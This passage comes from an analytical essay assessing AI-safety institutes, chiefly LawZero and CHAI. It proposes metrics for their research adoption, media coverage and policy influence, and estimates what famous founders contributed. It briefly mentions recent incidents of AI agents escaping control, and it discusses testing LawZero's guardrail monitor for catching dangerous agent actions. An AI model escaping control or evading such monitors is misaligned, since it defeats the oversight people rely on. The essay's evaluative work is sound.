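Bengio's appeals may make cooperation harder. In his October letter, he urges safety-minded employees to leave frontier companies and describes LawZero as "running our own race". Those employees would be the most likely to persuade a company to try the guardrail. But LawZero may not need the developers' approval. Be Giant presents the guardrail as a way to give control to the people who use and deploy AI. A bank or hospital might be able to run it on the AI agents it buys. That would be valuable uptake,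 although it would not count under any of the four grades.

### When adoption is the wrong test

Adoption may be an unfair test of LawZero because companies prefer methods that fit what they already do. Shah and colleagues say they concentrate on measures that developers can easily add to current training because they think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They accept that other approaches might offer stronger guarantees but doubt that these will be ready in time. A company following this policy would pass over a new way of training AI from scratch even if the idea were sound.

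This objection is right about Scientist AI's Predictor, because developers' lack of interest in it is weak evidence about its quality. The objection is much weaker for the guardrail, which LawZero intends to attach to existing models. If companies or their customers can easily try a finished guardrail and still don't want it, that will be a bad sign about its quality.

If companies can't reasonably be expected to adopt an institute's work, the work needs some other test. Otherwise the institute could say for decades that the industry wasn't ready. Bengio offered a possible test at LawZero's launch, when he said the aim was to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training it at full scale. That order makes sense, but much of the money is being sought and committed before the demonstration. Canada and Germany have committed up to C$300 million,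 and Bengio writes of a plan to raise billions more. Because the method remains untested, further funding can't be treated as the sign of progress.

A direct comparison would be better. LawZero could train small Predictors of several sizes and compare each with an ordinary language model trained with the same data and computing power. If the Predictors were more honest and did not fall further behind in ability as they grew, developers would have a reason to consider the design before anyone built it at full scale. If the gap in ability widened, LawZero would learn that without paying for a full-scale model. CHAI has already made a similar comparison with its house-building assistant, without any company having to adopt its work. After ten years, though, CHAI should also be able to compare an assistance game with full training from human feedback on the same language model.

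The guardrail should instead be compared with the harm classifiers that companies already use. Both would have to be set to block the same share of harmless actions, because a monitor can catch every attack by blocking everything. If each wrongly blocked 1% of harmless actions, and LawZero's guardrail caught 90% of dangerous ones while an ordinary classifier caught 70%, that would be substantial progress even if no frontier developer had bought the guardrail. The demonstrations planned for 2027 could include this comparison, preferably with outsiders choosing the dangerous actions and keeping them secret from LawZero until the test begins.

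## Measuring media attention and policy influence

A scientist who can't change how companies train their models may still persuade governments to regulate AI or the public to worry about it. Media coverage of these efforts is easy to count. Influence on laws is harder to establish, because scientists tend to report the meetings they attended, and governments seldom explain whose advice they followed.

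### How to count coverage

An evaluator should use one news archive for all the scientists, because archives differ in the newspapers and languages they cover. The search should pair each scientist's full name with "AI", because many people share surnames such as Russell. A wire story should count once even if forty newspapers print it, and so should an interview that other outlets rewrite.

The periods also have to be the same for everyone. Useful dividing lines are the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in AI development, and LawZero's launch in June 2025. Newspapers published far more about AI after ChatGPT, so the count needs a correction:

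share of coverage = items naming the scientist ÷ all items about AI

If a scientist's media mentions rise from 20 to 60 a month while coverage of AI triples, his share is unchanged, and one can infer little about him or his institute from the extra coverage.

Two people should then read the items independently and sort them by main subject. An item is about research if it mainly explains a result, and about warnings if it mainly concerns danger or the need for regulation. Profiles and coverage of prizes or funding go in a third group.

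Each claim of policy influence needs four further steps:

1. Write down the claim and its date.
2. Find the bill, amendment or official guidance that it refers to.
3. Follow that text to its final version.
4. Look for confirmation from the lawmakers or officials who wrote it.

Many claims fail at the second step because they refer only to a meeting.

### Russell's media coverage

In CHAI's 2022–23 report, Russell and his staff state that he gave "hundreds of invited talks and media appearances" in twelve months. They list a selection of 37 media items, which the table sorts by headline.

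| Main subject | Up to 19 March 2023 | 30 March to 31 May 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research result | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The pause letter, or a call to slow down | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Danger from AI, or the need to control or regulate it | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| General or unclear | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| All | 14 | 23 | 37 |

The only item on the list about research is a *Financial Times* story on the attack that beat superhuman Go programs. CHAI published 37 distinct papers that year, and only one clearly made a headline on the list.

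Sorting by headline is crude, because editors write headlines and Russell may well have explained assistance games at length in a podcast with a vague title. But even if half of the 14 unclear items were mainly about research, the total would rise only to 8 out of 37.

The list also contains repeats, since three items dated 30 April 2023 come from a single appearance on Sky television. Most of the list comes from the nine weeks after the pause letter, although staff may have found recent items easier to remember. The coverage mainly reflects demand for a distinguished scientist who would explain the danger, which is useful to the public but is weak evidence of the quality of CHAI's research.

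Some of Russell's earlier publicity also had financial help from Open Philanthropy, which recommended $17,000 for the publicity firm Press Shop to promote his book *Human Compatible*. The sum is about 0.3% of the funder's first grant to CHAI, and hiring a publicist for a book is normal. But a funder that pays for publicity shouldn't treat the resulting interviews as independent evidence that the work matters.

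### Russell's meetings with governments

The same CHAI report lists 31 dated meetings, speeches and other policy engagements, all between January and June 2023. Ten are keynote speeches, and seven concern autonomous weapons. Only one dated entry names a text Russell was trying to change. It describes a series of meetings with officials at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to revise its definitions of AI. An evaluator could compare the definitions before and after those meetings and ask the officials what he contributed.

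The report's opening summary is more flattering than the list. It includes Charles Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, among the people Russell engaged with, but the dated entry records a meeting with Schumer's staff. That meeting may have been more useful than one with Schumer himself, since staff often draft the laws.

The report also describes a brief to the US Supreme Court, co-written by CHAI's Jonathan Stray, about whether platforms should be liable for what their algorithms recommend. Someone cited the brief during oral argument, which is better evidence of influence than an invitation to speak. To show that it influenced the outcome, though, an evaluator would have to find its reasoning in the judgment, because a court can have other reasons for reaching a result that CHAI liked.

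### Did Russell change the EU's AI Act?

CHAI's boldest policy claim is that Russell's involvement was "instrumental" in making recommender systems "high-risk" in the EU's AI Act. Recommender systems select the posts and videos people see online. Companies that supply high-risk systems must meet strict requirements, including detailed documentation and human oversight.

When CHAI made the claim on 31 May 2023, a provision of this kind existed only in draft. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* (2023) describes it as a recent addition to the European Parliament's compromise text of 11 May. Parliament adopted it on 14 June as part of its negotiating position. Amendment 740, as published on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, covers very large social media platforms that use AI to recommend content made by their users.

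The provision did not survive negotiations with the EU's member states. When the two sides agreed in December 2023, the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* put recommender systems in the "minimal risk" category, with a "free-pass" from obligations. The final list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, omits them.

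| Date | Stage | Status of recommender systems |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2023 | Parliament's compromise text | High-risk on very large platforms |
| 31 May 2023 | CHAI's report | CHAI credits Russell with the high-risk status |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's negotiating position | High-risk on very large social media platforms |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Minimal risk |
| 2024 | Adopted law | Not on the high-risk list |

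A narrow rule covering some recommender systems did become law. Parliament's amendment 739, next to the one on social media, covered AI systems meant to influence elections, and the final law kept its wording almost unchanged. The European Commission's guidance in *Administration of justice and democratic processes* applies the rule to specialised recommender systems that target political advertising. CHAI did not claim credit for amendment 739, and the rule does not cover most of what social media platforms recommend.

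Lawyers may still find other ways to bring recommender systems under the Act. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions*, points to vague wording on access to self-employment, which might cover platforms where people earn a living from their posts. Nannini, in *From Categorical to Contextual*, examines how the Act's high-risk rules apply to recommender systems that profile their users. If regulators or courts adopted either argument, the result would resemble what Parliament wanted, though it would come about differently from the way CHAI described.

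It is also uncertain how much Russell contributed to the original amendment. Bertuzzi attributes the proposal to Green lawmakers. They may have acted on Russell's advice, since CHAI lists "multiple calls" with members of Parliament and Commission negotiators but gives no names or dates. An email with draft wording, or a statement from one of the lawmakers, would largely settle the question.

CHAI could not have known in May 2023 how the negotiations would end, so the claim was premature rather than dishonest. The fairest entry is "possible influence on Parliament's position, but none on the high-risk list in the adopted law".

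For catastrophic risk, the Act's recommender provision mattered less than the duties in the December agreement, which required companies with very powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, manage systemic risks and monitor serious incidents. If Russell's calls helped to bring about those duties, that would be a much greater success, but CHAI does not claim this in its report. He still has access to lawmakers. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* describes him warning members of Parliament in Brussels about "a loss of control".

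### Bengio's report for governments

Bengio's main work for governments is easier to document, because they asked for it. The countries that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 mandated a series of reports on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, with Bengio as chair. The second full report is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content. According to a press release for the International AI Safety Report, the UK Government commissioned the work, and the UK AI Security Institute houses the secretariat.

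The report is best described as a service to policymakers that requires research skill. It synthesizes existing evidence and, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes, makes no specific policy recommendations. Such a synthesis is scholarly work, and a good one can keep a government from relying on whichever expert it happens to know. But the five-step scale ranks new methods and results, so the report doesn't fit on it.

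It is simplest to record the International AI Safety Report separately, as policy work by Bengio. The report has 92 listed authors, so fractional counting would give him only about 0.01 of a paper for chairing the whole project. It also shouldn't count as evidence for LawZero, because the series began more than a year before LawZero opened.

The evidence that the International AI Safety Report was used is weaker than the evidence of demand for it. Its press release describes the report as "designed to support informed policymaking globally" and, in a statement about India's role as host of the 2026 AI summit, says it "is intended to help" people shape national strategies. Both phrases describe hopes, as is natural in a launch announcement, and neither identifies a law, budget or safety test that a government changed because of the report.

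The 2026 report came out on 3 February, so governments have had eight months to use it. An evaluator could search national AI strategies, parliamentary debates and regulators' impact assessments for its title, then read each passage to see how the report was used. Many will mention it without relying on it. A regulator dropping a safety test because the report had found it unreliable would be stronger evidence of influence than fifty mentions in ministers' speeches. The citations in Google DeepMind's safety plan don't count here, because DeepMind isn't a government.

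### Bengio's appeal to company staff

Yoshua Bengio also campaigns under his own name. The front page of his website lists nine recent or notable items: three opinion articles, two speeches, an essay on why AI agents misbehave, a research paper, the international report and an explanation of LawZero's technical plan. He chose the items himself, so they show what he wants visitors to read, not how newspapers cover him.

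Bengio addressed his latest opinion article, dated 8 October 2026, to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He concedes that staff at frontier companies have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with getting the next model ready to sell. He also rejects the argument that the United States must go faster to stay ahead of China. He writes that LawZero and similar groups lack time and "people like you".

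The letter is partly a job advertisement, so its effect is unusually easy to test. Patriquin reports that LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July 2026 and could grow to 100 within a year. LawZero could ask each of those 60 or so recruits whether they came from a frontier company, whether they had read the letter, and whether they were already planning to leave.

Counting resignations across the industry would be less reliable, because people were already leaving before the letter. Jacob Coxon, whom Bengio quotes in it, had left Anthropic a few weeks earlier. If five people a month were leaving frontier companies over safety before the letter and eight a month left afterwards, the letter could have caused at most about three of the eight monthly departures. Recent incidents in which AI agents escaped control might have caused those three instead.

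### Hinton's coverage without a safety institute

Hinton's media coverage can help estimate how much attention the founder of a safety institute would have received without it. He left Google in 2023 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, but did not found an institute to work on AI risk. Journalists could cover his resignation, prize and warnings, but had no new results from an institute of his own to report.

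Russell's institute, CHAI, had results to report, but only one item in its own list is clearly about them. Judging by subject, most of Russell's coverage in 2023 could have featured Hinton instead, as could much of what Bengio puts on his front page. This suggests that reporters are mainly interested in the scientist and the warning.

The volume of coverage needs a proper count. For LawZero's launch, a reasonable measure is

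(Bengio's items after ÷ before) ÷ (Hinton's items after ÷ before)

Suppose Bengio's coverage rose from 100 items to 180 in the six months after the launch, while Hinton's rose from 100 to 150. Dividing Bengio's growth by Hinton's gives 1.8 ÷ 1.5, or 1.2. The launch would account for a rise of about 20%, and the rest would reflect growing interest in famous scientists who worry about AI. The comparison would fail for late 2024, because the Nobel Prize increased Hinton's coverage.

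It is hard to justify an institute by its founder's media profile, because Hinton's case shows that fame and a clear warning are enough to attract coverage. An institute can still make the warning better, as CHAI's Go result did by giving Russell a concrete example of a superhuman system failing. An institute's staff can also follow a bill through months of amendments after the television interviews are over.

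### What followed the two statements of 2023

The pause letter, which Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Russell and Bengio both signed it, but the companies didn't stop. According to Patriquin, Bengio concluded that raising public awareness wasn't enough, so he began the research that became LawZero.

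In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI scientists and company heads, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement called for no specific action, which probably made it easier for company heads to sign and also means nobody can show that it failed.

Governments did start to take the subject more seriously. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how societies assess risk, notes that the question of extinction from AI had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit. The summit led to Bengio's reports. The two statements may have helped, but they came only months after ChatGPT, which had itself alarmed many people. CHAI's list records that Russell attended a meeting at 10 Downing Street on AI risks and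 opportunities on 20 March 2023, before the pause letter, so at least some officials were already interested.

### How warnings affect the public

One objection to such warnings is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not affect the results.

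Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, also the likelihood and impact of those outcomes. Headlines about existential risk modestly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

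The experiments found no consistent evidence that headlines about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, these headlines slightly increased concern about AI's capability to cause immediate harm. In the second, they lowered ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The third and largest experiment found no such drop, and participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

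This is good evidence against a simple form of the objection, that people have a fixed supply of worry and extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because the experiments did not measure newspapers' limited pages, parliaments' limited time or foundations' limited budgets. Participants also answered soon after reading a few headlines, whereas the real warnings have continued for years.

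Warnings may also alarm people without moving them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. They support this with a message test on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work in advocacy or communications, so they have a professional interest in better messaging, but their conclusion fits the finding that people worry more about immediate harms. If they are right, scientists who want public pressure for new laws may do better to talk about something other than extinction, even if extinction is their reason for speaking.

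### Is attention a legitimate goal?

A famous scientist is well placed to influence laws and attract recruits and money, all of which can make AI safer. A minister who doesn't read technical research may still listen to a Turing Award winner. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has appeared at public events with Bengio and praised LawZero when he presented the national AI strategy in June 2026, a few months before the government committed money to LawZero. The timing doesn't prove that Bengio's visibility won the funding, but it very likely helped. An institute that openly makes public influence one of its goals deserves credit for succeeding if it can point to a decision it changed, and not only to meetings and events.

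Talks and media appearances take time away from research and supervision. Suppose Russell's "hundreds" of talks and appearances meant 200, and each took half a day with preparation and travel. That would be 100 working days, or more than 40% of a normal year. CHAI kept publishing because students and affiliates write most of its papers, so a paper count would not reveal the supervision that students didn't get or the papers Russell never started. A survey of his students would be more informative than either the publication list or the media list.

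Critics also object to how much attention the subject itself receives. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop discussing a future "AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. If the risk of extinction is real, its dramatic nature is a poor reason to ignore it. But the critics are right that a famous name can make a claim sound better supported than it is.

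Bengio's October letter mixes several kinds of claim. He is an authority on how companies train AI models, but much less so on whether governments will regulate them in time or how China would respond if American companies slowed down. His statement that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" is a moral judgement, and being the most-cited scientist alive gives him no special standing on it. He is entitled to argue all of these points, but they don't deserve equal weight just because the same person makes them.

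His roles can also conflict. He chairs a report that avoids recommending policies, campaigns for particular policies under his own name, and leads an institute that would gain staff and money if the campaign worked. He is open about all three roles, and with more than 100 contributors, it would be hard for one person to bias the report's evidence. Still, the governments behind the series could remove the doubt by choosing a next chair who isn't raising money for a proposed remedy.

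## Estimating what would have happened without the famous founder

CHAI has published papers and many of its graduates work on AI safety, but some of this would have happened even if Stuart Russell had never turned to AI risk. Students who cared about the subject could have found other supervisors, and donors could have found other people to fund. Russell's contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without his involvement. Nobody can observe the latter, so any figure for his contribution rests on assumptions.

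The answer also depends on whether one imagines removing the founder or only the founder's fame. Without Russell, CHAI would have lacked his ideas and teaching as well as his name. A donor deciding whether to back a famous scientist needs a narrower comparison, with an equally able but little-known professor.

Credit for ideas is especially hard to assign, because someone else usually has them eventually. Fern and colleagues had come close to the assistance game by 2014, and someone would probably have added the human teacher their work lacked within a few years. If so, the main contribution of the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their co-authors was to make the idea available sooner.

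### After the prize

Economists have looked for cases where luck determines which of several equally good scientists become famous. Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, used the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics. The committee awards at most four medals every four years, and only to people aged 40 or under. Oded Schramm, whose work would probably have won him the 2002 medal, was born three weeks too early to be eligible.

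Borjas and Doran compared 47 Fields medallists with 43 "contenders", who had won other major prizes and whose early work other mathematicians cited heavily. Before age 40, mathematicians in both groups averaged about 3.4 papers a year. After the medal, the winners' output fell by about 24% relative to the contenders'. The winners' papers also drew fewer citations on average, and they took on slightly fewer students.

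The decline was partly due to medallists trying new subjects. Before the medal year, about 5% of the papers in each group were far from the author's usual fields. Afterwards the share rose to 10% for the contenders and 25% for the medallists. Borjas and Doran estimated that the medal led to 0.6 more papers a year in unfamiliar fields, and that each took about 0.2 years longer to prepare. Multiplying the two gives 0.12 years, or 12% of a medallist's time, which is half of the 24% decline. They suggest that extra leisure may explain some of the rest. The abstract of the journal version, Borjas and Doran (2015), reports the same pattern.

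Judging by Borjas and Doran's study, a famous scientist who turns to AI risk will publish less, at least for a while, and much of the drop will come from learning a new subject. A shorter publication list is therefore weak evidence that the scientist now prefers interviews to research. Changing subjects can also lead to valuable research. Stephen Smale, who won the Fields Medal for work in pure mathematics, went on to build the mathematical foundation of chaos theory. Borjas and Doran name two other medallists in their sample who opened up applied subjects far from their earlier work.

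The analogy has two weaknesses. First, the median medallist wins at 36, whereas Russell and Bengio were well past 40 when they founded their institutes. Second, mathematicians need little equipment, so fame mostly brings them freedom, while in AI it also brings computers and staff, which can raise output. Borjas and Doran make a similar point about prizes in the physical sciences. The study is therefore a better guide to what a founder will write than to what his institute will produce. At CHAI, for example, 27 of the 40 entries on the 2022–23 publication list are by people other than Russell.

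### The cost of changing fields

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hill and colleagues analyzed millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had. They called this the "pivot penalty".

The penalty for changing fields should be small for Russell and Bengio, who stayed within AI and kept most of their tools. It should be larger for Tegmark, who came from cosmology, and for Aaronson, who came from quantum computing. But Tegmark worked with Gurnee, who already knew the subject, and an experienced partner can help a newcomer avoid many mistakes. Aaronson never published his watermark, so citations can't show whether it carried a penalty.

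The penalty is also an average over ordinary careers, but famous scientists can choose their collaborators and get attention for work that editors might reject from an unknown scientist. They may still be set back in less visible ways, for example by spending a year on an idea that specialists have already abandoned.

### When a star dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) estimates the effect of losing a star scientist by following the collaborators of 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly. After the death, the collaborators' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5% to 8% on average, and the decline lasted.

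A loss of that size would remove one or two of the 27 entries listed under other people at CHAI in 2022–23. This almost certainly underestimates what Russell added. The scientists in the study had worked with their colleagues, often for years, before they died, and the survivors kept their jobs and whatever they had learned. If Russell had never founded CHAI, many of his colleagues there would not have had these advantages. Most of his contribution may have come from starting the centre, which the study does not measure because it covers only what a star contributes by staying.

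In a later study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked at everyone in the star's field, including people who had never worked with the star. They examined 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They identified the narrow topics each scientist had worked on by finding papers with similar keywords, titles and abstracts, then compared these topics with matched topics whose stars were still alive.

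| Papers on the dead scientist's topics | Change after the death |
|---|---|
| By former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, among the most-cited 1% of papers | about +38% |
| Total | +5.2%, which could be chance |

The growth came mostly from scientists who had done little or no work on the topic before. They wrote about its central questions but drew on other literature, and they often didn't cite the dead scientist. The stars had not obviously been blocking them. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review federal grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Most of the growth was in topics that had lost an especially accomplished star.

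This suggests that a famous founder could discourage rival approaches without meaning to. In 2016 AI safety had few rival approaches to discourage, because it had few researchers and CHAI was trying to attract outsiders. Researchers also felt free to criticise assistance games, as Carey did in 2017. The danger is greater with Bengio, whose institute could soon be one of the best-funded in the field. A doctoral student in Montreal who doubts that a system without goals is possible may find it easier to study something else.

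Azoulay and his co-authors warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure. Life scientists cluster in small, established specialities, whereas AI safety was barely a speciality in 2016. The study is still a useful reminder that a field doesn't gain everything its most famous member produces. Some of it replaces work that others would have done, and a few of them might have done it better.

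### Russell in 2016, Bengio in 2025

When Open Philanthropy funded CHAI, it wrote that it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic so focused on the risks of advanced AI, and of no other funder likely to give the centre substantial money soon. Besides his grant from the Future of Life Institute, Russell had about $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, a US military research funder, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Most of this money was already allocated or soon would be, and he did not plan to announce a centre without much more.

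Stuart Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. The upper figure, $1 million a year, would nearly have matched Open Philanthropy's $1.1 million a year. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the NSF's decision because it was months away and the competition was stiff. Without Open Philanthropy, CHAI probably would not have opened in 2016, but it might have opened later.

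The shortage of senior academics suggests that Russell was hard to replace, and the shortage of funders suggests the same about Open Philanthropy. If CHAI needed both, each can truthfully claim that CHAI would not exist without them. An evaluator who gave each of them full credit and added the two together would count CHAI twice.

The date matters because a first eminent supporter can change what other people are willing to do. Bengio says he changed his mind only after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. If no other scientist of similar standing would have taken up the subject sooner, Russell gave it about six years of academic respectability it would otherwise have lacked. This estimate is an upper limit, because some important work, such as training from human feedback, went ahead without CHAI's help.

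AI-risk research had become respectable by the time LawZero opened in June 2025. Frontier developers had safety plans and policies, and CHAI's graduates were running safety organisations. Another good group doing similar work would have added much less than it would have in 2016, and it would have competed with the others for staff.

LawZero's added value depends far more on its idea than CHAI's does. CHAI could do a lot of good even if assistance games failed, because it also trained people and made the subject easier to enter. LawZero has less to offer if its idea fails. But frontier developers have little commercial reason to train a goal-free system like LawZero's Scientist AI from scratch, and few scientists other than Bengio could have persuaded governments to pay for the attempt. He will deserve much of the credit if Scientist AI works. If it doesn't, LawZero will have added a modest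 number of papers to a crowded field, and other groups might have written them.

Canada and Germany partly wanted jobs and technological independence, so without Bengio they would probably have spent the C$300 million on other AI projects, few of them about safety. If so, funding LawZero took little money away from other safety research. Its hiring may hold back that research more, because experienced safety researchers are scarce and LawZero could take on about 60 people within a year.

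### Groups without a famous founder

MIRI, the Berkeley nonprofit that named the problem of fully updated deference, allows a rough comparison over the same years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded it in 2000, was not an eminent scientist in the sense used here.

| | CHAI | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2020 | $1.65 million | $7.5 million |
| Spending in 2021 | $1.25 million | About the same as in 2020 |
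| Planned spending for 2022 | About $1.75 million | About $6 million |
| Published research | About 36 papers a year | Little, because MIRI kept most of its work private |
| Training | Doctorates, postdocs and internships | Four-day workshops for computer scientists, which apparently ended with the pandemic |

Over 2020 and 2021, MIRI spent about five times as much as CHAI. A safety group did not need an eminent scientist to raise money, although MIRI had spent twenty years building support and received some large gifts in cryptocurrency. MIRI had less public output to show for its money than CHAI. In December 2020 it announced that the research programmes it had begun in 2017 had been disappointing, and most of its engineers left.

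Any of several differences other than Russell's fame could explain the gap in papers between CHAI and MIRI, so the gap doesn't show that his fame made CHAI more productive. CHAI belongs to a university, where students and professors need publications to advance. MIRI adopted a policy of secrecy and preferred abstract mathematics to experiments on existing systems. Other employers also pay many of CHAI's co-authors, so its budget understates what its papers cost. MIRI deserves credit for admitting that its main programme didn't work, which few institutes do.

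Younger groups show that researchers without fame can match or exceed CHAI on particular measures. FAR.ai has continued the research on Go programs, which ranks as high as anything CHAI has produced. METR has influenced company policy more directly than CHAI has, at least by its own account. MATS mainly trains safety researchers, and it attracts them without relying on one scientist's reputation.

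CHAI's former students work at all three groups, so none of them is independent of it. Without CHAI, these groups might be weaker, or Gleave might have studied elsewhere and still founded something much like FAR.ai. The comparison also favours obscure founders, because people tend to remember only their successful groups. A fair comparison would include the safety groups that little-known people started in the same years and that later closed.

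The ideal match would be a professor at a similar university who proposed a safety centre in 2016 and was not funded. Open Philanthropy knew of nobody comparably senior, but it may have known of less senior candidates. A list of the people it considered and what each did next would be more useful than another comparison between such different organisations.

### A low, a middle and a high estimate

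Some simple arithmetic can show how much of CHAI's output to attribute to Russell's fame. Suppose that output rises in proportion to money. Let m be the share of CHAI's money that an equally able but little-known professor would have raised. The rest of the money paid for work that this professor's smaller centre couldn't have done, and r is the share of that work which the same researchers would have done elsewhere. Then

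share of output due to fame = (1 − m) × (1 − r)

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised without fame (m) | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Remaining work done elsewhere anyway (r) | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Share of output due to fame | 8% | 30% | 72% |
| Out of 8 strictly relevant papers in 2022–23 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.8 |
| Out of 21 papers relevant under the loose rule | 1.7 | 6.3 | 15.1 |

The low estimate assumes that Open Philanthropy would have found somebody else to lead a centre. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a major priority for 2016 and believed that new academic centres were a common part of successful field-building. Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan were already at Berkeley, and the funder listed both among Russell's collaborators on the new centre. The estimate also assumes that most CHAI students, like Rohin Shah, were convinced that safety mattered before they joined.

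The high estimate of 72% assumes that almost nobody else could have won the grant and that most of the students would not have worked on safety without CHAI. The first assumption fits the funder's remark about senior academics, but the second is hard to reconcile with the histories of Shah and Filan, so the estimate is probably too high.

The middle column is a guess between the two. It is more sensitive to m, the assumption about money, than to r. Raising m from 50% to 80% cuts the estimate from 30% to 12%, while raising r from 40% to 60% cuts it only to 20%. The most useful evidence would therefore come from the people who made the 2016 grant, if they could say what they would have funded had Russell turned them down.

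The gain to the whole field is smaller than the gain to CHAI, because Open Philanthropy would have spent the money on something else. Let q be the relevant work the money would have bought elsewhere, as a share of what it bought at CHAI. The field's gain, as a share of CHAI's output, is (1 − m) × (1 − r − q). The middle estimate falls from 30% to 15% if q is 30%, and the low estimate falls to zero if q is 40%. But q was probably small, because few other groups could have used the money well in 2016.

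The estimates omit two effects of fame that would raise them. A famous professor may attract better students than a less famous one with the same funding, and may make it easier for people outside his centre to publish on the subject. The second effect may be Russell's largest contribution, and none of it appears in CHAI's publication list.

### What the founders gave up

A scientist who founds an institute gives up other work, and people who fear advanced AI would not miss some of it. Bengio's earlier research helped make AI systems more capable, and few people at LawZero would want more of it. But such research probably slows very little without him, because so many others do it.

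A better comparison is with the other safety research Bengio could have done. He and a few students could have tested the relabelled data on a small model in his university laboratory before he raised tens of millions of dollars and hired staff. That might have produced the missing experiment sooner, but it would have left him less able to build the system at full scale if the experiment succeeded.

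Aaronson gave up the least, since he spent two years working with OpenAI and then returned to his own subject. Sutskever may have given up the most, because a safety method he discovered at OpenAI could have gone into models that millions of people use, while SSI has no product to put one in. But companies don't always adopt the methods developed by researchers working with them. OpenAI declined to release Aaronson's watermark.

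In his October letter, Bengio asks safety researchers at frontier companies to make the same trade as Sutskever. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on who replaces them. If a company hires someone nearly as good, its safety work loses little and LawZero gains a researcher. If the company leaves the post empty or hires someone who cares less about the danger, the loss could exceed the gain. A year after each recruit arrives, LawZero could ask them who now does their old job.
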